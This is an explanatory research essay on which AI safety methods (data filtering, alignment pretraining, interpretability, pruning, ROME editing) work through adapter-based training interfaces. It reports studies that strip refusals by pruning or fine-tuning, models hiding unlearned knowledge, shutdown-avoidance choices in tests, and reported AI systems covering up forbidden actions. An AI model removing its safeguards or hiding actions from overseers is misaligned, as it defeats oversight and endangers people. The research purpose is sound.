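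The filter began with a blocklist of terms that Llama 3.3 70B extracted from 24,453 documents on risky biology. The team removed every pretraining document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, it tried two versions of the filter. The strict version removed every document with at least two of the terms, or 9.4% of the total. The other used a small classifier to identify and keep the harmless ones among them, and removed only 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used in training.

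When the team scored each possible answer separately, so the models couldn't compare options, the filtered models did no better than chance on the risky biology. Filtering did not harm their general abilities. The team then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Two of the four attack runs used adapters, so a researcher could run much the same test on a protected model through the interface.

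A second study, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), is about behaviour instead of knowledge. It tested whether a model that reads about badly behaved AI systems becomes more likely to act like them. The team started from the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model and trained further models of the same size, changing only the text about AI. Their test describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the topics in the first column of results but not those in the second.

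| Training data | Topics in the synthetic documents | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% synthetic documents on misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% synthetic documents on aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit survived later chat training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the last model in the table chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI, which was more misaligned than the ordinary model after pretraining, was less misaligned after chat training, so testing only after pretraining would have given the opposite ranking. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, too many for the team to repeat runs with different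 random seeds, so the smaller differences are less certain.

By the formula above, training a model in either study took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, or 0.4% of MAI-Base-1's pretraining. Both teams needed text from stronger models, but neither needed access to a frontier model's weights. Tice and colleagues had six other models write about 15 million documents, totaling about 11 billion tokens. Sampling on that scale can be done through the interface, but to a security team it would look very much like someone collecting answers to train an imitation, so a company would need to approve such projects in advance.

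Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models can't use tools or carry out long tasks, and they did not try to study advanced behaviours such as pretending to be aligned during training. To find out whether the effect holds in a frontier model, a safety team would need its documents included in the final pretraining run. It could give the documents to the pretraining team and later test the model by sampling, without handling the weights. A control would be harder to get, because a company won't pretrain its largest model twice to see what the documents changed. The best available comparison is probably two branches from one late checkpoint.

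Moonshot AI made a comparison of this sort with a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters. The company removed cyberattack-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in a test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, K3.

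Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot removed security data from mid-training and reinforcement learning. K3's original pretraining was unchanged. The cuts prevented 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the model would otherwise have gained over K3, or about a sixth. Most of the improvement in hacking therefore came from training that Moonshot kept, such as general coding. The control model, which kept the security data, is better at hacking than the version Moonshot gave away, so anyone who repeats the experiment has to guard the control more carefully.

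### Can fine-tuning imitate these changes?

Much of this research could move to an interface if training at the end had the same effect as changing the data from the start. For adding a behaviour, it mostly does. Tice and colleagues trained one model on documents about aligned AI only after the rest of base training, in an extra billion tokens, half of them synthetic. After chat training, it chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on such documents throughout, with about eleven times as many synthetic tokens.

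The experiment used full-parameter training. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter would need about 500 million trainable parameters to hold the information in a billion tokens, which is large for a model of this size. A smaller version of the experiment would probably still have some effect, since the reward-seeking study instilled new beliefs with rank-32 adapters and 20 million tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering pretraining data with circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods for suppressing knowledge after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains adapters in several layers so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations, while harmless text still does. The two methods initially looked about equally good. But after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to the suppressed biology, the circuit-broken models quickly recovered that knowledge, while the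 filtered models did not. A researcher who used circuit breaking to imitate filtering would correctly measure how little the model appears to know, but would badly underestimate how long the effect of filtering lasts.

Circuit breaking wouldn't run on Tinker in any case, because its loss compares activations.

O'Brien and colleagues also rewrote the biology papers with false information and mixed them into the last stage of pretraining. This didn't suppress the knowledge any better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology taught the models enough about the subject to guess well.

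When given a passage that contained the answer, models trained on filtered data could still use it, while circuit-broken models mostly couldn't. Combining filtering with circuit breaking worked best overall, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the passage.

The advantage of filtering may not extend beyond facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models that had never read toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models that had. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Tice and colleagues' results are broadly consistent with this, since removing text about AI helped much less than adding good examples. A lead could reasonably have projects on tendencies try the interface first, and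 give projects on missing knowledge the compute to pretrain small models.

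## Interpretability research on weights and activations

An adapter-based interface hides most of the weights and activations that interpretability researchers work with. Pretraining researchers can usually train small models of their own instead, but interpretability researchers often need access to an existing model because they want to know how it computes its answers.

How much access a project needs to a model's internals depends on its method. Probes and sparse autoencoders read activations, while patching and steering change them. Influence functions require gradients with respect to the base weights, and parameter decomposition splits the weight matrices into components.

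### Reading activations

A probe, the small classifier described earlier, finds only what the researcher already has labels for. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels:

1. The model reads a large amount of text, and the researcher stores one layer's activations *h* for every token.
2. An encoder turns each *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f = max(0, W_e h + b_e)*.
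3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations, *ĥ = W_d f + b_d*.
4. Training adjusts both to minimise *‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ*. The penalty pushes most features to zero on any one token. The decoder's vectors have a fixed length, since otherwise training could dodge the penalty by shrinking *f* and enlarging *W_d*.
5. The researcher, or a language model, reads the texts that activate each feature most and gives it a label.

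Interpretability research of this kind needs activations in bulk. With 8,192 activations per token at 2 bytes each, a billion tokens produce about 16 terabytes from a single layer. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3-8B, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. The GPT-4 autoencoder's features missed so much that when its output replaced one layer's activations, the model predicted text only as well as it would have after a tenth of its pretraining compute (recounted in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026).

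### Changing activations

A probe can show that a layer contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests this by moving activations from one run of the model into another. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is":

1. Run the France prompt and store its activations at every layer and token.
2. Run the Italy prompt and subtract the log-probability of "Paris" from that of "Rome". Suppose the gap is 6, compared with −6 on the France prompt.
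3. Run the Italy prompt again, but replace the activations at one layer and one token with the stored ones.
4. Measure how far the gap moves. If it falls to −3, the patch has produced (6 − (−3)) / (6 − (−6)) = 75% of the full change.

Repeating this for each of 5 tokens in each of 80 layers takes 400 runs and shows where the model handles the country's name. The server could store and swap the activations itself, so patching is impossible on Tinker only because no call lets users replace activations partway through a run.

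Steering adds a chosen vector to a layer's activations, *h′ = h + αv*. One common way to find *v* is to take the average activations on, for example, honest answers and subtract the average on dishonest ones. A rank-one adapter can approximate steering because it adds multiples of a single vector to a layer's output. But the multiple changes with the input, and the researcher would still need activations to find *v*.

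Steering results need more testing than they usually get. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the strength *α*. Two other vectors each steered well towards their own task, but their sum steered the model towards an unrelated one. Researchers therefore can't assume that doubling a vector's strength will increase the effect they tested, and they have even less reason to assume this on a different model.

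### Tracing behaviour to training data

When a model does something strange, researchers may want to know which training documents caused it. Retraining without each document would answer this but is far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the answer from gradients. Let *q* be the gradient of the behaviour's log-probability with respect to every base weight, and *g* the gradient of the loss on one training document. The estimated influence of that document is

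*I = −qᵀH⁻¹g*

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A positive value means that training more on the document would make the behaviour more likely. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against *g*. The inverse of *H* reduces the effect of directions in which the loss rises steeply, because the rest of the training data already holds the weights in place there.

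For a model with 100 billion weights, *g* alone takes 200 gigabytes at 2 bytes per number, and *H* would have 10²² entries. Researchers approximate *H* layer by layer and compute each product as they go instead of storing the gradients. In 2023, Anthropic used such an approximation on models with up to 52 billion weights.

Bucknall and Trager describe the access needed for interpretability research as observing gradients without applying the resulting updates. Tinker applies the updates but does not show researchers the gradients.

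Adapter gradients can still provide a rough version of the base weights' gradients. The gradient for the adapter matrix *B* is *s g_y(Ax)ᵀ*, where *g_y* is the gradient at the layer's output. This equals *s*(*g_y xᵀ*)*Aᵀ*, and *g_y xᵀ* is the gradient for the base matrix *W*. In a new adapter, *B* is zero, so the model still behaves like the base model, and *A* is random. The gradient for *B* is therefore a random compression of the base gradient. With a rank-32 adapter, a base gradient with 8,192 columns is compressed to 32. Dot products of two compressed gradients estimate those of the full gradients, up to a constant factor.

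The researcher would get each compressed gradient by taking one Adam step with a large *ε*, which makes the step proportional to the gradient, and then exporting the adapter. At rank 32 on an 8-billion-parameter model, each document would require about 175 megabytes. This method might work for a few hundred suspicious documents, without the correction for *H*, but not for a pretraining dataset. The company would also have to let the researcher see the documents.

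### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition looks for the parts of the weights that carry out a computation. Current work builds on a method from Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Like singular value decomposition, it writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. But it can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and it chooses them by their effect on the model's output:

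1. Start with *W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …*, where training will adjust every *u* and *v*.
2. For each input, small networks read the activations and predict how important each piece is, from *g* = 0 (the model can do without it) to *g* = 1.
3. Multiply each piece by *m = g + (1 − g)r*, where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with *g* = 1 keeps its full strength, and one with *g* = 0.2 gets a random strength between 0.2 and 1.
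4. Run the model with the weakened matrices and compare its output with the original.
5. Adjust the pieces and the predictors so that the pieces add up to *W*, the output changes little, and the importances stay low.

If the predictor wrongly treats a piece as unnecessary, randomly weakening that piece changes the output and the loss rises. The 2025 paper decomposed only toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to small transformers, and in April 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their version, VPD, also searches for the values of *r* that raise the loss most, since random values seldom include the worst combination.

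VPD split the model's 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of them remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 for each token. With only those pieces active, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its pretraining. The pieces withstood a 20-step search for damaging combinations, which produced a divergence of 0.8 from the original output, but not a 160-step search, which produced a divergence of 25.

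VPD requires every weight matrix, the activations that enter each one, and gradients through altered copies of the model. It also takes a lot of compute. Based on the dimensions in the paper, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being analyzed.

A company that ran VPD on its server and returned the pieces would be giving away the weights, because the pieces add up to them. With all the pieces switched on, the small model's loss was 2.72, almost the same as the original's. To keep the weights private, the server would have to withhold the pieces and return only descriptions of what they do.

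Parameter decomposition needs more access than any other method here, but this hardly matters for now because it is also the furthest from being ready for a protected model. Its developers changed the method many times during the project and expect to change it again, so they need to edit the code, which they can do on their own 67-million-parameter model.

#### Circuit tracing with replacement layers

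Circuit tracing asks how parts of a model work together to produce one answer. The usual version first replaces the feed-forward layers with approximations that are easier to read:

1. Record what enters and leaves each feed-forward layer on a large amount of text.
2. For each layer, train a transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input through a long list of features that are mostly zero.
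3. Substitute the transcoders for the layers and run a prompt. An active feature *i* adds *fᵢdᵢ* to the residual stream, where *dᵢ* is the direction it writes. A later feature *j* reads along its own direction *eⱼ*, so the direct effect of *i* on *j* is *fᵢ(dᵢ·eⱼ)*.
4. Keep the features and links that account for most of the answer.
5. Check the result by switching the same features off in the original model.

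Effects that pass between tokens also go through attention, so the researcher needs the attention patterns and some of the attention matrices too. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) replaced attention in GPT-2 as well, using separate transcoders for queries and keys.

The product *dᵢ·eⱼ*, which researchers call a virtual weight, is the same for every prompt. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) recall in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, because the two features they connect were never active together. A diagram of the model's connections based on the weights alone would include many that do nothing, so researchers need activations on real text to tell which ones matter.

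Step 2 may be unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits directly through a model's own neurons and found that neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features. A company would then not need to train and store replacement layers for each new model.

### Training with a loss on activations

Some projects look as if they should pass because they train an ordinary adapter on ordinary text. Circuit breaking, the method that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtered pretraining data, is one. Its loss is

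*L = a · max(0, cos(h₀, h)) + b · ‖k₀ − k‖*

Here *h₀* and *h* are the original and trained models' activations on harmful text, and *k₀* and *k* are their activations on harmless text. The cosine starts at 1 because the new adapter has changed nothing yet. Training pushes it towards 0, which makes the activations on harmful text perpendicular to the original ones. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values.

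Tinker's custom loss can't compute *L* from log-probabilities, because two models can give every token the same probability and still have different middle-layer activations.

The method used for custom losses could be extended to activations, with the researcher's machine computing the slope of *L* with respect to each activation. But the server would have to send 8,192 numbers per token for each layer instead of one log-probability per token, and those numbers are the activations the company wants to keep private. It would be safer for the company to add this loss to the server's built-in list. The researcher would then supply the texts, the layers, *a* and *b*, and get back only the value of the loss.

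Scoring activations is easier to support than differentiating through them. If the server ran a fixed probe on each of the model's attempts and returned one score, the researcher could use that score as a reinforcement learning reward through existing API calls. Goodfire's essay on "intentional design" describes using interpretability to guide training and gives reducing hallucinations as a very early example. Training on a probe's score can raise the score without improving the behavior the probe is meant to measure, so a team should not also rely on that probe for monitoring.

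The table lists what each method would need from a server.

| Method | What it uses | A model researchers have used it on | Missing call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | One layer's activations and labels | Claude Opus 4.8 (activation monitor) | Fit a probe and return its accuracy |
| Sparse autoencoder | One layer's activations on very many tokens | GPT-4 | Train the autoencoder and return feature strengths for a text |
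| Patching and ablation | Activations from one run, or zeros, inserted into another | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (ablation) | Run a prompt with certain activations replaced |
| Steering | One vector per steered layer | Llama-3-8B | Sample with a vector added |
| Influence functions | Base-weight gradients for the behaviour and for each document | 52 billion parameters | Score documents by their influence |
| Parameter decomposition | All weights, activations, and gradients through altered copies | 67 million parameters | None that the company could fix in advance |
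| Circuit tracing | Feed-forward inputs and outputs, attention patterns and matrices | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Trace a prompt and return a pruned graph |
| Loss on activations | Activations of the original and trained models, and gradients through them | 6.9 billion parameters | Train with a listed activation loss |

### Interpretability work that passes

A researcher can also train a model to report on itself. For example, the researcher could invent preferences for choosing a flat, in which noise matters three times as much as rent, and train an adapter on choices that follow these preferences but never state them. The researcher then asks the model how heavily it weighs noise and rent, and compares its answer with the invented preferences. The next step is to train the model on accurate reports about some kinds of choice and test it on kinds the reports never mentioned. This requires only ordinary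 training and sampling, so it could be done on a protected model today.

The experiment can show that the model's reports are accurate, but not that they come from the same computation as its choices, because the model may have learned the description separately. Determining whether they do would require activation patching or a similar method.

Adapter-based training interfaces cannot be used to train models that put activations into words, because those models take activations as input. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, hosts one such model for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. It worked surprisingly well on simple concepts, but its makers could not reproduce more complex results, such as finding a model's plans for a line of poetry.

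### Recent findings about neurons

Some surprising interpretability results from late 2026 are about neurons, the individual units inside feed-forward layers. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation, superposition, is that a network with too few neurons uses each one to represent several concepts, so researchers must separate the concepts before they can interpret the network.

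*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this explanation is mostly wrong. The paper treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "neuron poles". It estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated OpenAI project that Cammarata started had put the interpretable share at about 1.7%, using older models and tools.

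In this account, much of what looked like random mixing comes from neurons gradually extending to neighbouring concepts. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last stages would seem unrelated to anyone who saw only those two.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. Other evidence supports the hypothesis. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active both for a question about a password cracker and for one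 about the author of a Gospel. Although the questions are unrelated, the neuron made the word "John" more likely in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the apostle.

This claim is weaker than Cammarata's, because a neuron that served unrelated functions in different texts would still pass Shone and Dunlap's test.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the loss by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of neurons, a second model could distinguish passages that activate a given neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

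*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched, and that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when that expert is counted. The same post applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron is readable, the full explanation of one token may therefore get longer as models grow.

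VPD gives some independent support for the optimistic view. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) notes that VPD found fewer active pieces than neurons in the feed-forward layers. If the neurons encoded many extra concepts, one would expect more pieces than neurons. The result is from one very small model, and Linsefors is a coauthor of the VPD paper.

All these neuron studies needed open weights, or at least free access to activations. If the findings hold up, they would simplify a server-side operation, because a company could return the labels of the most active neurons on a prompt without training a dictionary first. The labels are fairly safe to share, but the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream are not, because each one is a column of a weight matrix. In the common design with three matrices of equal size per feed-forward layer, a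 full set of these vectors is a third of that layer's weights.

### Whether open models are enough

Open-weight models are mostly sufficient for developing interpretability methods. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, for example, reads out the concepts a model represents at an intermediate layer, using gradients that measure how changes there affect what comes later. Fitting it takes many backward passes, but the result is one linear map per layer. Neuronpedia offers versions for 36 models, the largest of which is Llama 70B. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved lens that discards noisy gradients, which was released with a demonstration on an open Qwen model.

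Model size is also less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. Cammarata reports similar neuron results in models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. Researchers who need a very large model can now download one, though running one is harder.

Methods that transfer to other models still need adjusting. Neuronpedia found that swapping concepts through the lens easily oversteered smaller models, so it had to select fewer layers for them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check whether the neuron findings apply to companies' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer directly.

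The argument for needing the protected model is strongest when the question is about that model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully reverse-engineering models and towards work that could affect safety within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and computer systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Researchers can't learn this from an open model that never took the action, however similar its architecture.

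Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Lindsey cites, reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both results are about behaviour, but they mean that a safety team learns less from reading text, which is most of what an adapter-based interface returns. Reading activations can provide some of the missing information, as it did when the monitor on Claude Opus 4.8 checked for signs that the model knew it was being graded.

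Behaviour can also make a model seem to lack knowledge it still has. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how. Those models could have passed a test that only sampled their answers. Open models were enough to cast doubt on the methods, but a company that wanted to know whether its own model had forgotten the knowledge would have to look inside that model.

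*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) goes further and says that some interpretability and alignment research needs direct access to parameters, which interfaces alone do not provide. It counts this among the benefits of releasing weights, and one of the two organisations behind it, Z.AI, releases open models. The claim is fair for work like parameter decomposition but too strong for audits, because a server-side operation can often return the result the auditor needs.

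As interpretability becomes more useful for safety, more of it will need access to protected models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a shift at Google DeepMind, much like Anthropic's, from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly solving problems. A team that wants to reverse-engineer a neural network can choose almost any network, but a team that wants to catch a particular model misbehaving has to study that model.

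A research lead can have method developers work on open models. Once a method works on several of them, the company can usually run a fixed version of it where the protected weights are held. NNsight and NDIF already let researchers run activation experiments on remote open models in a similar way. Investigating a new kind of incident will sometimes require a measurement that nobody has built yet, and then a few named investigators need direct access to the model that caused it.

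## Pruning, weight editing and quantization

Researchers who prune, edit or quantize a model read its weights and activations, as interpretability researchers do, and use them to compute new weights. Pruning sets some weights to zero. Editing rewrites a few of them to change something the model has learned, and quantization rounds all of them to save memory. Tinker's API has no function for any of these.

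An adapter can hold the resulting change only if the change has low rank.

| Change to one weight matrix | Rank of the change | Fits a rank-32 adapter? |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing scattered weights | Usually full | No |
| Removing one neuron | 1 | Yes |
| Removing six output directions | At most 6 | Yes |
| Rewriting one fact with ROME | 1 | Yes |
| Rounding every weight | Usually full | No |
| Adding independent noise to every weight | Full | No |
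| Adding noise through random *B* and *A* | At most 32 | Yes |

Even when an adapter has room for an edit, someone has to read weights or activations to work out what the adapter should contain, except for the two kinds of noise. An adapter that removes part of a matrix has to contain a negative copy of that part, so a company that returned the adapter would reveal that part of the model.

### Pruning

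The simplest way to prune a model is to zero its smallest weights, but this works badly on large language models. A small weight can matter a great deal if its input is large, and in models above roughly 6 billion parameters a few inputs are about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, took this into account with a method called Wanda:

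1. Run 128 passages of ordinary text through the model. For each input *j* to a layer, compute the norm ‖*Xⱼ*‖, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all tokens.
2. Give each weight the score *Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖*.
3. In each row of the matrix, set the lowest-scoring weights to zero, for example half of them.
4. Recompute the activations with the pruned layer in place and move on to the next layer.

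In a row with weights 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, whose inputs have norms 1, 2, 20 and 1, multiplying each weight's size by its input norm gives scores of 0.5, 0.4, 2.0 and 0.3. To prune half the row, Wanda removes the second and fourth weights, which have the lowest scores. Pruning by size alone would remove the second and third, even though the third has the highest score.

The table shows average accuracy on seven tests after each method zeroed half the weights in the linear layers.

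| Model | Unpruned | Smallest weights removed | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 60.0% | 46.9% | 54.2% |
| LLaMA 65B | 67.0% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 67.1% | 60.9% | 67.0% |

An older method, SparseGPT, also adjusts the weights that remain. It did about as well as Wanda, but computing its scores can take 300 times as long. *Wanda++* (2025), a later variant of Wanda, adds gradients to Wanda's score.

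Wanda damaged the larger models much less, so a team that tested it on a small model would probably overestimate the harm to a frontier model. But the models tested are old, and multiple-choice tests can miss damage that would show up in long answers.

#### Why an adapter can't hold the change

Pruning can make a high-rank change to a weight matrix even when it removes very few weights. Setting weights to zero is equivalent to adding a matrix that contains the negative of each removed weight and zeros everywhere else. If a researcher removes one weight from each row of an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, each from a different column, only about 0.01% of the weights change. But no row of the added matrix is a combination of the others, so its rank is 8,192.

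An adapter can't approximate the change well either. If the removed weights were random numbers in random places, the best rank-32 approximation would capture at most about 1.6% of the change, measured by squared size. A full-parameter service can represent the change, but none of Fireworks' training calls sets chosen weights to zero and keeps them there.

Switching off a whole feed-forward neuron requires only a rank-one change, which zeroes the column through which the neuron writes its output. A rank-32 adapter can therefore switch off up to 32 neurons in each layer. This is enough to test a few neurons of interest, but it doesn't help make the model smaller.

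#### Finding the weights behind refusals

Safety researchers use pruning to find where a model stores a behaviour. If removing a small set of weights stops the model from refusing harmful requests but leaves its other abilities intact, those weights were probably important mainly for refusing.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tried this on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat models. They collected the models' refusals of 420 harmful requests and a set of ordinary questions and answers. For each weight they computed a score called SNIP, |*W* · ∂*L*/∂*W*|, which estimates how much the loss on an answer would change if that weight were set to zero. They then removed weights that scored high on refusals but not on ordinary answers.

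The second condition was essential. When the team removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, the 7-billion-parameter model stopped refusing, but its accuracy on ordinary tests fell from 58% to about 35%. When the team kept the weights needed for ordinary answers, removing less than 3% of the model's weights made nearly all the attacks succeed, and accuracy stayed above 50%. The team counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked typical refusal phrases, so some of the answers counted as successes may have been nonsense.

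Wei and colleagues also removed directions instead of single weights. They ran a singular value decomposition on each layer's outputs, found the six directions most important for refusals, and removed the part of each that didn't overlap with the 96 most important for ordinary answers. The model then complied with 71% of plain harmful requests and 97% of requests with an adversarial suffix, a string chosen to defeat refusals. Its accuracy stayed at 58%. The change has rank 6 at most, and Wei and colleagues note that a LoRA update can implement it. But a researcher using Tinker can't compute it, because the calculation requires *W* and the layer's activations.

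Ordinary training is enough for someone who only wants a model that no longer refuses. In the same study, fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples raised the model's compliance with harmful requests to 53%, and 100 examples raised it to 94%. The team then froze the weights it had linked to safety to test whether this would protect the model. Even with 67% of all weights frozen, 100 examples raised compliance to 89%. Locating the refusal weights therefore did not provide a defence, probably because training can bypass them by changing other weights.

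SNIP takes the absolute value of each weight's score, so it can't distinguish weights that promote an answer from weights that suppress it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) refines the method by keeping the sign, so it can remove only the weights that help the model produce harmful answers. It also spares the weights that harmless tasks need. The paper concludes that different types of harm share one mechanism.

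Such a map of weights is more credible if it doesn't depend on the prompts used to make it. To check this, *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) proposes repeating the search with several safety datasets and measuring how much the resulting sets of weights overlap, both before and after excluding weights that ordinary tasks use. Wei and colleagues drew their harmful requests from a single collection and tested one model family, so their 3% figure is not a reliable estimate for other models.

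### Editing a fact

Weight editing changes one fact a model has learned without retraining the model. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first used a form of activation patching on 1,000 facts to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, retrieves them. The model's middle feed-forward layers had the strongest effect, at the last token of the subject's name.

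ROME treats the second matrix *W* of such a layer as a memory. The activations that enter it are a key *k*, which identifies the subject, and the output *Wk* is a value, which holds what the model knows about it. To make the model believe that the Space Needle is in Paris:

1. Put about 50 short random texts in front of "Space Needle", run them through the model, and average the activations that enter *W* at the name's last token. This gives the key *k\**.
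2. Use gradient descent to search for an output *v\** that makes the model answer "Paris" but leaves its idea of what the Space Needle is mostly unchanged.
3. Compute *C*, a matrix that records how the entries of *k* vary together over a sample of Wikipedia.
4. Replace *W* with

*Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)*

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the output the researcher wants and *W*'s current output. *C⁻¹* reduces the change along directions common in ordinary text, so the edit disturbs other facts less.

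For example, let *W* and *C* both be the 2×2 identity matrix, and choose *k\** = (1, 1) and *v\** = (3, 1). *W* returns (1, 1) for this key, so the difference from *v\** is (2, 0). Dividing by *k\*ᵀk\** = 2 gives Λ = (1, 0), so the update has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). The new matrix has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). It returns the desired (3, 1) for the key (1, 1) and still returns (1, −1) for the perpendicular key (1, −1).

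#### The edit is an adapter

The update is a column multiplied by a row, which is the form of a rank-one adapter. If *B* is Λ, *A* is (*C⁻¹k\**)ᵀ and the scaling factor is 1, the adapter produces the same model as the edit. A rank-32 adapter can hold up to 32 such edits to the same matrix.

However, computing the edit requires activations from the middle of a layer for *k\**, many more of them for *C*, and gradients through a replaced activation for *v\**. Tinker provides none of these. A researcher can't get them from an open model instead, because a key from one model can't be used in another.

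The researcher would also have to upload the finished adapter to the server, which Tinker doesn't appear to allow. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* page describes how to save an adapter, export it, share it with other users and load it again from a Tinker path. The company's *tinker checkpoint* reference lists eight commands, including ones to delete, download and publish a saved adapter, but none to import one.

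Several inference services do accept adapters made elsewhere. Together AI takes them from Hugging Face or a storage archive, and its deployment command merges the adapter into the base model. Fireworks AI accepts them for some base models, and the matrices it supports include the feed-forward output matrix that ROME edits. Cloudflare accepts adapters up to rank 32, in files under 300 megabytes. Someone who computed a ROME edit on an open model could therefore serve it through one of these companies today.

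A company with a secret model should be more careful about adapters that researchers upload than about adapters trained on its own server. A researcher who can choose every number in an adapter could make it copy a particular activation towards the output, then estimate that activation's value from the log-probabilities.

#### Whether training can replace editing

If the aim is only to change an answer, training works about as well as ROME. On a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after ROME and 99.6% after fine-tuning one layer. The reward-seeking study also changed models' beliefs by training them on documents. Researchers need ROME for evidence about where a fact is stored, because successful training doesn't show that.

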